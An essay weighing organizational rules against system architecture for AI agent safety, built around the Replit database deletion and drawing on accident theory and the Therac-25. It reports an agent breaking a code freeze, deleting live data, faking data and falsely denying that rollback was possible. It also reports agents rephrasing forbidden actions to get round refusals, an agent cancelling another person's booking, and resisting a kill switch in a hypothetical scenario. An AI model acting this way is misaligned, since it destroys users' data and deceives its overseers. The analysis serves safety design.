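# Whether AI safety failures are better addressed by organizational rules or by system architecture

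## The two positions and one incident they explain differently

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. Agents write and run software, query databases, send email and make bookings. Some have also deleted data that a business needed or broken into someone else's computers. After such a failure, people tend to offer one of two diagnoses. The organizational diagnosis is that the company lacked a policy, a review or a responsible person, and should add one. The architectural diagnosis is that the system allowed the agent to do the harmful thing, and engineers should rebuild it so that the agent can't. Companies have limited time and regulators have limited powers, so it matters which diagnosis deserves more of their effort.

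### How an agent comes to act

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, passes on instructions, and carries out or refuses its actions. A tool is a function the harness offers, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database. When the model's output requests a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

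The harness works with permissions, usually passwords or access keys that somebody gave it. A database checks the key, but not whether the person who set the task would approve of the command. Under the old security principle of least privilege, each program or person should have only the access its task needs. Security engineers also use sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. An affordance is an action that a system makes possible or easy for its user, whether a person or an agent. Deletion is an affordance when there is a delete button, or when a key happens to permit it.

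### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit. Replit's agent writes and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language, a practice known as "vibe coding". According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he had a prototype within hours, and by July 17 he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports, and then it deleted his live database.

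The fullest account comes from SaaStr itself, which counted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles in the lost database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze. Fortune (2025) described the freeze as "a protective measure intended to prevent any changes to production systems", and in many software companies that is what a freeze is. On Replit it was a request, typed into a conversation. SaaStr says that Lemkin repeated it eleven times in capital letters. (The Register connects the eleven warnings with a different offense, a database of 4,000 fictional people, so the number shouldn't carry much weight.)

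During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries came back empty, and it ran destructive commands. The commands reached real records because the app used a single database for both development and the live site. SaaStr calls the shared database the biggest issue and partly accepts the blame, saying that nobody there had imagined the app would be set up that way.

The agent then reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin found that the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. On July 20 the agent broke another freeze, seconds after Lemkin had posted that there was no way to enforce one.

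Press coverage emphasized the agent's confession to a "catastrophic error of judgement", and SaaStr repeats the idea that it "panicked". Neither is good evidence about the cause. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) lists false reports about their own actions among the known weaknesses of agents, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The established facts are that the agent issued a command, its key allowed it, and nothing blocked the command before it ran.

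Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, said it "should never be possible" and promised a refund and a postmortem, CPO Magazine reported. According to SaaStr, within 72 hours he had announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent confined to the development database. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the company's documentation and planned a discussion mode that would leave the code unchanged. It offered the database separation as a beta for new apps before extending it. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes to the live database's structure take effect only after the user publishes the app and approves them. SaaStr concluded that the separation would have prevented the deletion, but that a true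 code freeze was still not possible.

For people who favor architecture, this is a nearly perfect case. The warnings, perhaps eleven of them, did nothing, and one missing barrier explains the whole loss. If the agent had only had access to a test database, the same bad command would have wasted an afternoon.

The organizational reading starts earlier, with the people who left the barrier out. In *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a post on the company's blog, Thom explains that the old design used a single database because it made changes simpler. So Replit sold a convenient default to people who were not programmers. SaaStr loaded real people's records into the database without finding out where they would be stored, and Lemkin at first believed the agent rather than the manual about recovery. People can also undo the repair. In the Replit forum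 thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, the first poster understands the reasons for the separation but still finds it annoying. One reply suggests pointing the live app at the development database, which would put customers' data back where the agent can write to it.

Both readings are true. One explains why the command worked, and the other explains why it could keep working for so long without anyone objecting.

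### Four remedies, and one that straddles them

Much of the disagreement comes from grouping together safety measures that fail in different ways. An organizational rule is a policy, procedure, review, staff training requirement or assigned responsibility that works only if people follow it. An instruction to the agent is a rule given to the model in words. A built-in limit is a property of the system that blocks or narrows an action regardless of the model's output. Training changes the model itself before anyone gives it a task.

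| Remedy | What has to go right | What it looks like in the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational rule | People know the rule and keep to it | Someone must find out where live data sits, and test a restore, before an agent starts work |
| Instruction to the agent | The model reads it correctly, retains it and gives it priority | The code freeze, in capital letters |
| Built-in limit | Engineers put it in the right place and nobody removes it | The agent's key does not permit changes to the live database |
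| Training | The model's learned habits carry over to this situation | The model stops and asks before it deletes anything |
| Approval step | The system holds the action, and a person judges it well | The user must approve a structural change before it reaches live data |

The freeze belongs in the second row. In the Replit case, a model failed to follow an instruction. No employee broke a policy, though people often cite the case as proof that "policies" don't work on agents. The case is strong evidence against relying on instructions, but very little evidence about whether a company with a proper review would have caught the shared database in advance.

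Bellay and colleagues explain why agents can fail to follow instructions. A model can process only so much text at once, and as a session fills with code, error messages and results, earlier instructions can lose their influence or drop out of view. An agent may also reject a forbidden action, rephrase it several times and end up doing much the same thing. They borrow a distinction from safety research between the "person approach" to error, which tries to correct the individual, and the "system approach", which changes the surroundings so that errors do less harm. They place the training of agents under the person approach. This classification is useful because training is often counted as architecture simply for being technical, although it makes a model more careful without changing what the model can access.

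An approval step holds an action until a person allows it, which combines a limit with a rule. The harness enforces the wait, and nothing the model writes can release the action, so that part is a limit. The person's judgment works as a rule, since it protects anyone only if the person reads and understands the request. Replit's publishing screen combines both. It flags changes that could remove data and lets the user try them on a copy first, but a user who renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked loses the data in it, even when the software works as intended. The Plan mode that Real Python describes, in which Replit's agent drafts a task list before it touches code or data, is similar because its usefulness depends on how carefully someone reads the list.

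### The case that words cannot constrain actions

In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) defends close to the strongest form of the architectural position. Fokou argues that safety instructions and an attacker's text pass through the same mechanism in the model, which can't reliably tell them apart. Instructions also weaken as a conversation grows, and a successful attack spreads when one agent's output becomes another's input. Fokou groups training with prompting because both improve the model's judgments but neither constrains its actions. He compares this to a computer whose users are given a security policy that the operating system doesn't enforce.

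Fokou's alternative splits the agent into two processes. One holds the model and can only propose actions, and the other holds the tools. A validator between them has four tiers: fixed rules, then automatic classifiers, then a separate language model that sees only the proposed action, and finally a person. An error at any tier blocks the action. The system also labels sensitive data, so it can block a web request containing a password that the agent read several steps earlier. It saves a copy of a file before the agent overwrites or deletes it.

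To test the validator, Fokou assumed the worst about the model and replaced it with a program that sent 280 harmful actions straight to the validator. The default settings blocked 277 of them and allowed all 50 legitimate actions. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones. Early runs had exposed gaps, such as certain password files that no rule covered. Fokou closed these gaps before reporting the scores, so the scores partly measure how well the rules fit the test.

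In preliminary runs with the model in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack, with the validator on or off. This result is more awkward for Fokou's argument, because training, the remedy Fokou considers insufficient, was enough for these three models in these runs. Only a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, went along with harmful requests in a brief manual check. Fokou replies that architecture is insurance in case training fails. That insurance is sensible, but its value depends on how often training fails, which a test that removes the model can't measure. The Replit deletion arguably supports Fokou's argument better than the 280 attacks do, because the model's judgment failed even though there was no attacker and the instruction was plain.

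Fokou acknowledges gaps in the design. The validator checks the command that runs a script but not what the script does, so an agent could write harmful code into a file and then run it. The system also cannot recall an email once it has been sent. Although Fokou criticizes human approval for requiring constant oversight, the design's last tier relies on it, with a cap on the number of requests so that users don't get into the habit of approving everything. Someone also has to write the fixed rules and notice what they miss.

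### The case that somebody has to own the risk

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) is about who should be responsible for the risks of AI agents. Software companies usually make the owner of each component responsible for its faults. Iyer argues that agents cause problems that fall outside any single component. A tool's behavior can drift from its description. A series of actions can cause harm even though each step was permitted. One team's agent can also pass an uncertain output to another team's software, which handles it as fact.

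In one of Iyer's scenarios, a team updates its model, and the answers keep the same average but vary more. The change doesn't cross any of the team's alarm thresholds. Another department's software, which treats each answer as exact, begins to fail occasionally, and that department spends weeks looking for the fault in its own code. Everyone has followed procedure, but nobody is responsible for checking how the model and the software work together.

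Iyer turned the idea into a scoring model. For each failure scenario, a type of team gets 0 to 2 points each for its ability to detect the failure, to contain it and to pass it to an accountable person. A total of 2 or less means the team is effectively uncovered in that scenario. Conventional software teams and teams that mix ordinary software with AI recommendations had no uncovered scenarios, while teams that run autonomous agents had five out of 15. Iyer then gave those teams named owners for the three neglected places, without adding any monitoring or power to stop anything, and all five gaps closed.

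Iyer says openly that the result is derived rather than observed in real teams. It rests on the premise that teams running agents lack these owners today. Iyer supports that premise with documented incidents, using Replit as the example of an agent acting outside its scope, and with the opinions of three senior engineering managers. The scoring also favors ownership. Because the points are added together, a failure with a clear owner (2) and a partial means of containment (1) clears the threshold even if nothing would detect it (0). A deleted database could therefore clear the threshold even if its owner learned of the loss only from a customer.

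Iyer's practical advice is better than the model. It gives each neglected place an owner, a signal that alerts the owner, and authority to act. For chains of actions, that means a monitor that reports effects outside the agent's scope and a kill switch for the run. A working kill switch has to be engineered, so the strong form of the ownership argument includes limits as well as rules. It holds that limits appear where somebody is accountable for their absence. Replit's history fits this claim, since separate databases were already standard practice, according to Thom, yet Replit announced them only after a customer had publicly lost data.

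### Refusing to choose

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, sort the failures behind several incidents of 2026 into those of the model and those of the system around it, and find a good number of each. In their most ordinary example, reported by ABC News, an Australian asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation, removed the person at the front of the queue, and could not put that person back. The user had not asked for this, which points to a failure of the model, but the booking service also accepted the request, which points to a failure of the system. Lu and Bengio classify the system failure as "excessive or poorly defined affordances" because the agent could reach operations that the normal screen never offered to customers. Fixing either fault would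 have prevented the removal.

In Lu and Bengio's design, a planning component proposes actions, and a harness controls its information, tools, permissions and network connections. Before a consequential action, independent checks and a supervisory model estimate the consequences. The harness then allows the action, adds restrictions, requests another plan, refers the decision to a person or falls back on a safe alternative. The supervisory model could be Bengio's "Scientist AI", a system trained to predict consequences without pursuing goals. People set the goals, the boundaries and the list of decisions that need approval, and governance makes organizations accountable and lets them compare evidence. Lu and Bengio offer no experiment, and a call for defense in depth doesn't help a company that can afford only one more layer this year decide which to add.

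### What evidence would favor each side

Part of this dispute is about facts. The architectural position becomes stronger if the same model, given the same task and instructions, does harm with broad access but not with narrow access, and stronger still if it can finish the task with narrow access. It would also become stronger if companies with good policies and named owners had as many agent incidents as careless ones. The organizational position becomes stronger whenever an investigation finds that a suitable limit was available but nobody switched it on, or that staff worked around it. The best evidence for this position would be a drop in incidents after a company named an owner and changed nothing else. Iyer derived this effect but did not measure it.

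The Replit case can't settle the matter. Replit announced its changes together, so even a perfect record since then wouldn't show whether the separate databases or the better documentation prevented further incidents. Separating their effects would require a controlled experiment that recreates the incident and changes one thing at a time.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events, including the Replit deletion, in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They lean toward the combined view ("Agent failures are system failures"), but they warn that the registry can't be used to calculate failure rates or show how well controls work, because nobody knows how many agent runs the records were drawn from or what would have happened under different controls. In 92 of the records there was no attacker, so a test made up of attacks, like Fokou's, covers only part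 of what goes wrong.

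## What theories of accidents predict

Since the late 1970s, sociologists and engineers have argued about whether rules or design better prevent accidents in nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and medical machines. They have produced several theories of why safeguards fail. These theories imply different repairs, so they also give different predictions about which safeguards will work for AI agents.

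### Perrow and the normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed Normal Accident Theory after much of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains the theory through two properties of systems. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. It has tight coupling when trouble in one part spreads quickly to others because there is no slack, no time to wait and no substitute at hand. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands them.

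Four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse. Perrow calls this a system accident. It is "normal" because the possibility is inherent in the design, even if it rarely happens.

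Perrow's theory gives a reason to distrust the usual response to an accident, which is to add an alarm, backup or procedure. Each addition is one more part that can interact with the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson disagree with Perrow about a good deal, but their *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) gives an example. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in a demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. According to the publisher's description of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system also helped produce the Chernobyl meltdown.

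Rules face a different problem when a system is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires central command, because events move fast and only people at the top of the organization see the whole system, while complexity requires discretion at the bottom, where people can make sense of odd details. Perrow saw no clear way to have both. He therefore recommended making the most dangerous systems simpler and more loosely coupled, shrinking them, or shutting them down.

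An agent that has a dozen tools, works alongside other agents and acts within seconds looks both complex and tightly coupled. An engineer who accepted Perrow's theory would be wary of Fokou's four-tier validator and Lu and Bengio's supervisory model, because both add parts, and would prefer Replit's separate databases, which removed a connection. Treating "architecture" as a single remedy tends to obscure this difference between adding parts and removing connections.

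The Replit deletion was what Perrow calls a component failure, not a system accident, because it followed a simple sequence from a command through a key to a database. Perrow says component failures are vastly more common than system accidents and considers them preventable. The entry also excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger from true system accidents because they resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. In Perrow's view, preventable accidents keep happening because of pressure to produce, investigations that stop once they can blame an operator, and companies that pass the cost of accidents on to the public. His pessimism about design therefore doesn't apply to a failure like Replit's, which his theory explains by organizational causes.

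The theory is also hard to test as a forecast. Perrow's chart of industries rests largely on judgment, and a decade without system accidents in the industries it rates as complex and tightly coupled doesn't count against the theory, because such accidents should be rare even there. Perrow does cite work by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported the theory. Without a similar measure for agent systems, calling one "tightly coupled" is a useful warning but not much of a prediction.

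### Organizations that seldom fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick asked the opposite question, why some organizations that do dangerous work have so few disasters. High-reliability theory grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. According to the theory, certain practices explain their record, and Dulac and colleagues reduce these to four. Leaders give safety and performance equal priority, and everyone agrees that they should. Training gives people shared responses, so that they can act on the spot in a crisis without breaking the chain of command. The organization learns from near misses and imagined failures as well as from disasters. It also duplicates equipment and people. On a carrier, for example, at least three people help set the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

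Dulac and colleagues object that these organizations are not the kind Perrow described. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it by dividing the airspace into sectors, restricting handoffs between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers did so in peacetime, when officers could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Dulac and colleagues also quote La Porte and Consolini, who wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". NASA never knew that much about the space shuttle. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could have destroyed it, some of them with backups, and it flew with over 3,000 waivers for problems nobody had fully resolved.

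Leveson, one of the three critics, has a rival theory to promote, but the damaging quotation comes from the other camp. Neither the people who train a language model nor the people who deploy it have nearly complete technical knowledge of it. High-reliability practices should therefore help with the parts of an agent system that staff understand, such as who holds which keys and whether a backup restores. They should help much less with the model's next mistake, because nobody can rehearse for it.

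On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and this practice may carry over to AI better than the rest. Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor can stop a landing but can't order one. A person needs far less knowledge to decide to stop than to decide to proceed, as long as stopping is safe.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the same evidence in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. Few organizations have had stronger reasons to do what high-reliability theorists recommend. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective. The organizations often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they did draw were counterproductive. The interests of particular groups, production pressure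 and "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan later argued that redundancy may do more harm than good.

Perrow is not a neutral source for this result, and Sagan's sample consists of cases in which something went wrong. Perrow complains in the same entry that investigators who find conditions A and B at an accident never visit the plants that had A and B but no accident. That complaint also applies to Sagan's sample, and a near miss is by definition a case in which something prevented an accident. The finding about learning is harder to dismiss. A company that plans to make its agents safe through incident reviews is relying on the same process that Sagan found failing under military discipline.

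### Layers with holes

Both camps could use the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which a series of barriers stands between a hazard and a victim. Each barrier has holes, and harm occurs when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* the analysis of risks divides the holes into latent and active failures. Latent failures come from management decisions and flawed design, and can go unnoticed for years. Active failures are the errors and violations of people on the front line. Replit's shared database was a latent failure, and the destructive command was an active failure by an agent in the front-line worker's role.

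Layering is as powerful as the picture suggests only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose each of three barriers misses one harmful action in 100. If their failures are independent, all three miss only one harmful action in a million (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). But if one harmful action in 1,000 has a feature that defeats every barrier, at least one in 1,000 gets through, and a fourth barrier with the same weakness would not stop those actions.

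Shared causes are common in accident records. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had made the same mistake on each, fitting new oil plugs without the sealing rings. Reason's own latent failures also undermine independence, since one round of budget cuts can open holes in several barriers. When an agent system uses one language model to check another, a shared cause is also plausible, because the two models may have learned the same blind spots. OpenAI has already seen supposedly independent layers fail.

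### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks all of these accounts focus too much on components breaking. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had followed an instruction that, if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were. The computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the flow of cooling water stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

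Every component in the reactor worked as specified, but the design lacked a constraint, a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe. The missing constraint was that water must flow whenever catalyst does. Leveson bases her theory, STAMP, on constraints and whatever enforces them.

The controller that enforces the constraint may be a person or a machine. It needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how the process works and what state it is in, and feedback that keeps the model accurate. A thermostat's model has one or two variables, while an air traffic controller's has many. Accidents happen when nobody has imposed the constraint, or when the loop that should enforce it fails. The controller may give the wrong command, the command may not take effect, or the feedback may be late, missing or false.

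The same loop repeats at higher levels. Operators supervise the computer that moves the valves. Managers control the operators through procedures, staffing and budgets. Regulators control the company through standards and inspections, and a legislature controls the regulators. Each level imposes constraints on the level below and depends on reports from it. Leveson therefore treats managers, procedures and software as parts of one structure. An interlock and a written procedure both enforce constraints, so an engineer can ask of either whether it can enforce its constraint and whether anyone would find out if it stopped working.

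Leveson's more recent *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) maps management terms onto the control loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority is the set of actions it can take, and accountability works at least partly through feedback. Iyer's scoring model looks weak by this standard because it can pass a controller that has no feedback.

Leveson also shows how a single event can support both diagnoses that people offer for agent failures. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo. The flight computer matched the letter to a different beacon, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of that keystroke, each complete in itself. They include a pilot who did not check the new course, a computer that gave no warning, an airline that had not trained its crews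 about duplicate names, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Leveson warns that the explanation an investigator settles on may reflect the investigator more than the crash.

That warning is fair, but a theory in which every level contributed to every accident doesn't help a company with one free engineer decide where to assign that engineer. Leveson's own emphasis also varies. In the 2004 paper, Leveson insists that engineers must build safety into the design, but also cites studies that found management commitment and safety culture to be the most important factor in accidents.

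### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is the case that best brings the levels together. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and some died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

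The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. Producing X-rays required a beam current about 100 times stronger, with a target and a filter in the beam's path to convert and weaken it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received far too much radiation. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had guarded against this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. In the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these checks into software, which one programmer had written with very little documentation. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure.

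The Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20's hardware interlocks, which the Therac-25 lacked, limited the consequences, and no patient was hurt. The two machines differed in other ways, but they shared a manufacturer and the bug, which makes the comparison cleaner than most in accident history.

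Feedback also failed at several levels. The instruments that measured radiation could not measure the concentrated beam correctly and showed a low dose. In Hamilton, Ontario, the display showed "no dose", so the operator followed normal practice and pressed the key to proceed, making five attempts in all. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a typical single treatment was about 200. Operators had grown used to error messages, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses said her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

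Complaints to AECL did not stop the accidents. After the first one, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire without spreading its beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a small switch, could not reproduce the fault, and announced that its repair had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it already knew about Hamilton. It gave Tyler the same assurance in March, and the machine injured a second patient there three weeks after the first overdose.

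Regulators heard little because American law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. In November 1985, however, Canada's radiation bureau asked for an independent interlock on the turntable. It also wanted a dose-rate fault to shut the machine down fully, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing a key. AECL installed no interlock and only cut the permitted retries from five to three.

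After another patient in Yakima received an overdose in January 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not ensure safety. An FDA director wrote, in a memo that Leveson and Turner quote, "I am not convinced that there are not other software glitches". The agency insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable and had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment in the meantime. The repairs also included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner give much of the credit to the hospitals that used the machine, whose meetings with AECL and the regulators resolved in a day issues that had remained open after a year of correspondence.

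The architectural diagnosis correctly identifies what would have protected the patients, while the organizational diagnosis explains why twenty months passed between the first overdose and the order for an interlock. During that time, a consultant, a regulator and a clinic's lawyer all asked AECL for an independent check on the turntable. Their requests were sound but achieved nothing until someone had the power to take the machine out of use. This supports the claim from Iyer's work that limits appear where somebody is accountable for their absence, but adds the condition that the accountable party must be unable to refuse.

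Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A harness that uses one language model to approve another's actions relies on software even more, because the backup itself is software.

### Why engineered safeguards rank above procedures

Occupational safety specialists express the preference for interlocks in a ranking called the hierarchy of controls. Eliminating the hazard ranks first, followed by substituting something less dangerous. Engineering controls, such as guards and interlocks, rank third, above administrative controls, which are rules, training and warning signs. Protective equipment ranks last.

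A physical safeguard depends on fewer people acting correctly, and less often, than a rule does. A guard on a saw needs a competent designer and regular maintenance, while a rule about keeping hands away from the saw needs every worker to obey it on every shift, even when tired or behind schedule. Leveson reports that operators modify their written instructions even in nuclear plants, and that the changes usually make sense given their workload. Workers who want to put pressure on an employer without striking sometimes "work to rule", following every procedure to the letter, which can bring production close to chaos. A company that relies on a procedure is therefore relying on something its staff must bend to get the work done.

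The ranking places some architectural measures above rules and others below them. Not connecting an agent to live data is elimination, and giving it a read-only copy is substitution. A validator that inspects each command is a guard, one level lower. Staff policies are administrative controls, and so, in effect, is an instruction typed to the agent. A backup resembles protective equipment, the lowest level, because it reduces the injury after everything else has failed, yet a backup saved Lemkin's data. Dulac and colleagues draw a similar division within engineering, putting eliminating hazards, simplifying and decoupling well ahead of redundancy and added protection systems, which they consider among the least effective and most expensive methods.

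All of this assumes that somebody has identified the hazard. In 2014, a reactor exploded during a restart at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. According to Leveson's analysis, both designers and operators believed that the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. When the reaction began, an automatic system closed a line to keep liquid out of the gas flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. The protective devices had worked as designed, but one of them had made the accident worse by stopping the flow of gas. Halting an AI agent partway through a database migration could do harm in the same way.

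The ranking also assumes that a guard stays in place. The pesticide plant at Bhopal, in India, had many layers of protection, but its managers switched off the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff until any slight error could cause a disaster. Built-in limits therefore need organizational rules to keep them in place. Trials in workplaces and hospitals provide partial evidence on whether the ranking is correct.

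### An agent that searches for gaps

Most accident theory does not account for a system that looks for ways around its safeguards. An AI agent with a task to finish may do something close to this, because when the harness refuses one action, the model's next output is often another action toward the same end. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, notes that the holes in Reason's barriers "open and close at random", and that the Swiss cheese model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action".

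An agent that varied its actions blindly would need about a million attempts to get past the three independent barriers described earlier, each of which misses one harmful action in 100. But if each refusal reveals which barrier was responsible, and the agent can keep whatever got it past the earlier ones, it needs only about 100 attempts per barrier, or 300 altogether. Real attempts are not random draws, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that layers can lose most of their combined strength without any of them becoming weaker. Capping retries and alerting a person after repeated refusals are simple measures that could help.

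Perrow's theory fits this case somewhat better, because an agent searching for alternative routes can find interactions that nobody planned. The theory predicts that designers will fail to list the gaps in advance, and that removing connections will work better than guarding them. High-reliability theory depends on alert people noticing small anomalies early, which is difficult if the agent makes hundreds of attempts before anyone looks at a log.

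Drawing on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, Leveson argues that organizations under pressure to cut costs drift toward the edge of safe practice. This drift is a kind of optimization, in which people try shortcuts and keep the ones that save effort, so it will sometimes cross the safe limit unless something enforces that limit. An AI agent can go through the same process in minutes. On this view, limits that depend on the agent's cooperation will erode just as procedures do, and the agent will try to get around limits that hold, so someone has to receive reports of its attempts.

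*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's method to AI. STPA, the hazard analysis that goes with STAMP, has four steps. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws the control structure, lists the control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could happen. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration. Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular trouble when a person supervises an AI system that works much faster. In one of their scenarios, the controller uses a kill switch, but the system complies only when shutting down does not interfere with its goals.

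Their most useful observation is that an AI system inside the controlled process can affect the rest of the loop, including the sensors that the human controller relies on. The Therac-25's instruments showed the wrong dose because of a physical limitation, whereas Replit's agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, and Lemkin believed it for a while. An agent's account of its own work is therefore poor feedback, and a control structure needs a separate source, such as the database's log.

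Barrett and colleagues leave managers, regulators and multi-agent systems out of their detailed analysis. Managers and regulators are the upper levels that made Leveson's theory relevant to organizational rules, so without them a company can't use the framework to decide whether to spend its next month on a review board or on an access key with narrower permissions. The framework produces a list of hazards, and Barrett and colleagues say that no such method guarantees a complete list.

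There is also little evidence that the parent method prevents accidents. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with older techniques exist, and describes the best one, from a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, a conventional team of experts recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

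## Trials of rules and engineered safeguards in workplaces, hospitals and offices

The hierarchy of controls predicts that engineered safeguards will outperform rules. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction on loggers, nurses, surgeons and office workers, and most of the results support it. Some rules also worked well, though, and the studies suggest possible reasons.

### Injuries at work

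Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues made the widest comparison in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022). They reviewed 100 studies of 120 attempts to prevent accidents, from a search that ended in July 2015. Sixteen studies were randomized trials, 30 compared workers who got a safety measure with workers who didn't, before and after it began, and 54 followed injury rates over time. The reviewers rated about a third of the studies as high quality and a quarter as moderate.

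They sorted the measures by what each one tried to change. Some aimed at individuals, through information campaigns, training or physical exercise. Others aimed at a group's shared habits, for example by coaching its leaders. "Structural" measures changed the conditions of work through laws, inspections, company procedures or engineering, such as installing machine guards, providing safer tools or removing hazards. A final class combined several approaches.

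The table gives some of the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference, and 0.5 means it halved the odds of an injury. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Odds ratio | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering that protects workers whether or not they decide to use it | 0.31 (0.24–0.42) | Pooled trials and controlled comparisons |
| Combined measures aimed at both workers and organizations, all including some engineering | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) | Pooled controlled comparisons |
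| Inspections and enforcement | 0.77 to 0.93, depending on the length of follow-up | Mostly controlled comparisons |
| Voluntary safety consultations | 1.05 (0.92–1.20) | One randomized trial |

In their review, Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence that measures directed at the group or organization work better than measures directed at individuals. They count engineering as an organizational measure, so this finding is not evidence for organizational rules in particular. The review contains little evidence on how well company policies and procedures work alone. It found a single study of them, about preventing robberies in small liquor stores, and that study's measures included better lighting.

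A study in West Virginia found that giving logging company representatives eight hours of training, along with site visits and incentives, had no measurable effect on injuries (odds ratio 1.00). In another study there, companies replaced much of their chainsaw work with tree-cutting machines, and the odds of injury fell by almost three quarters (odds ratio 0.27). The training result is imprecise, with an interval from 0.44 to 2.27, and companies that can afford such machines may differ from the rest in other ways, but these limitations are unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

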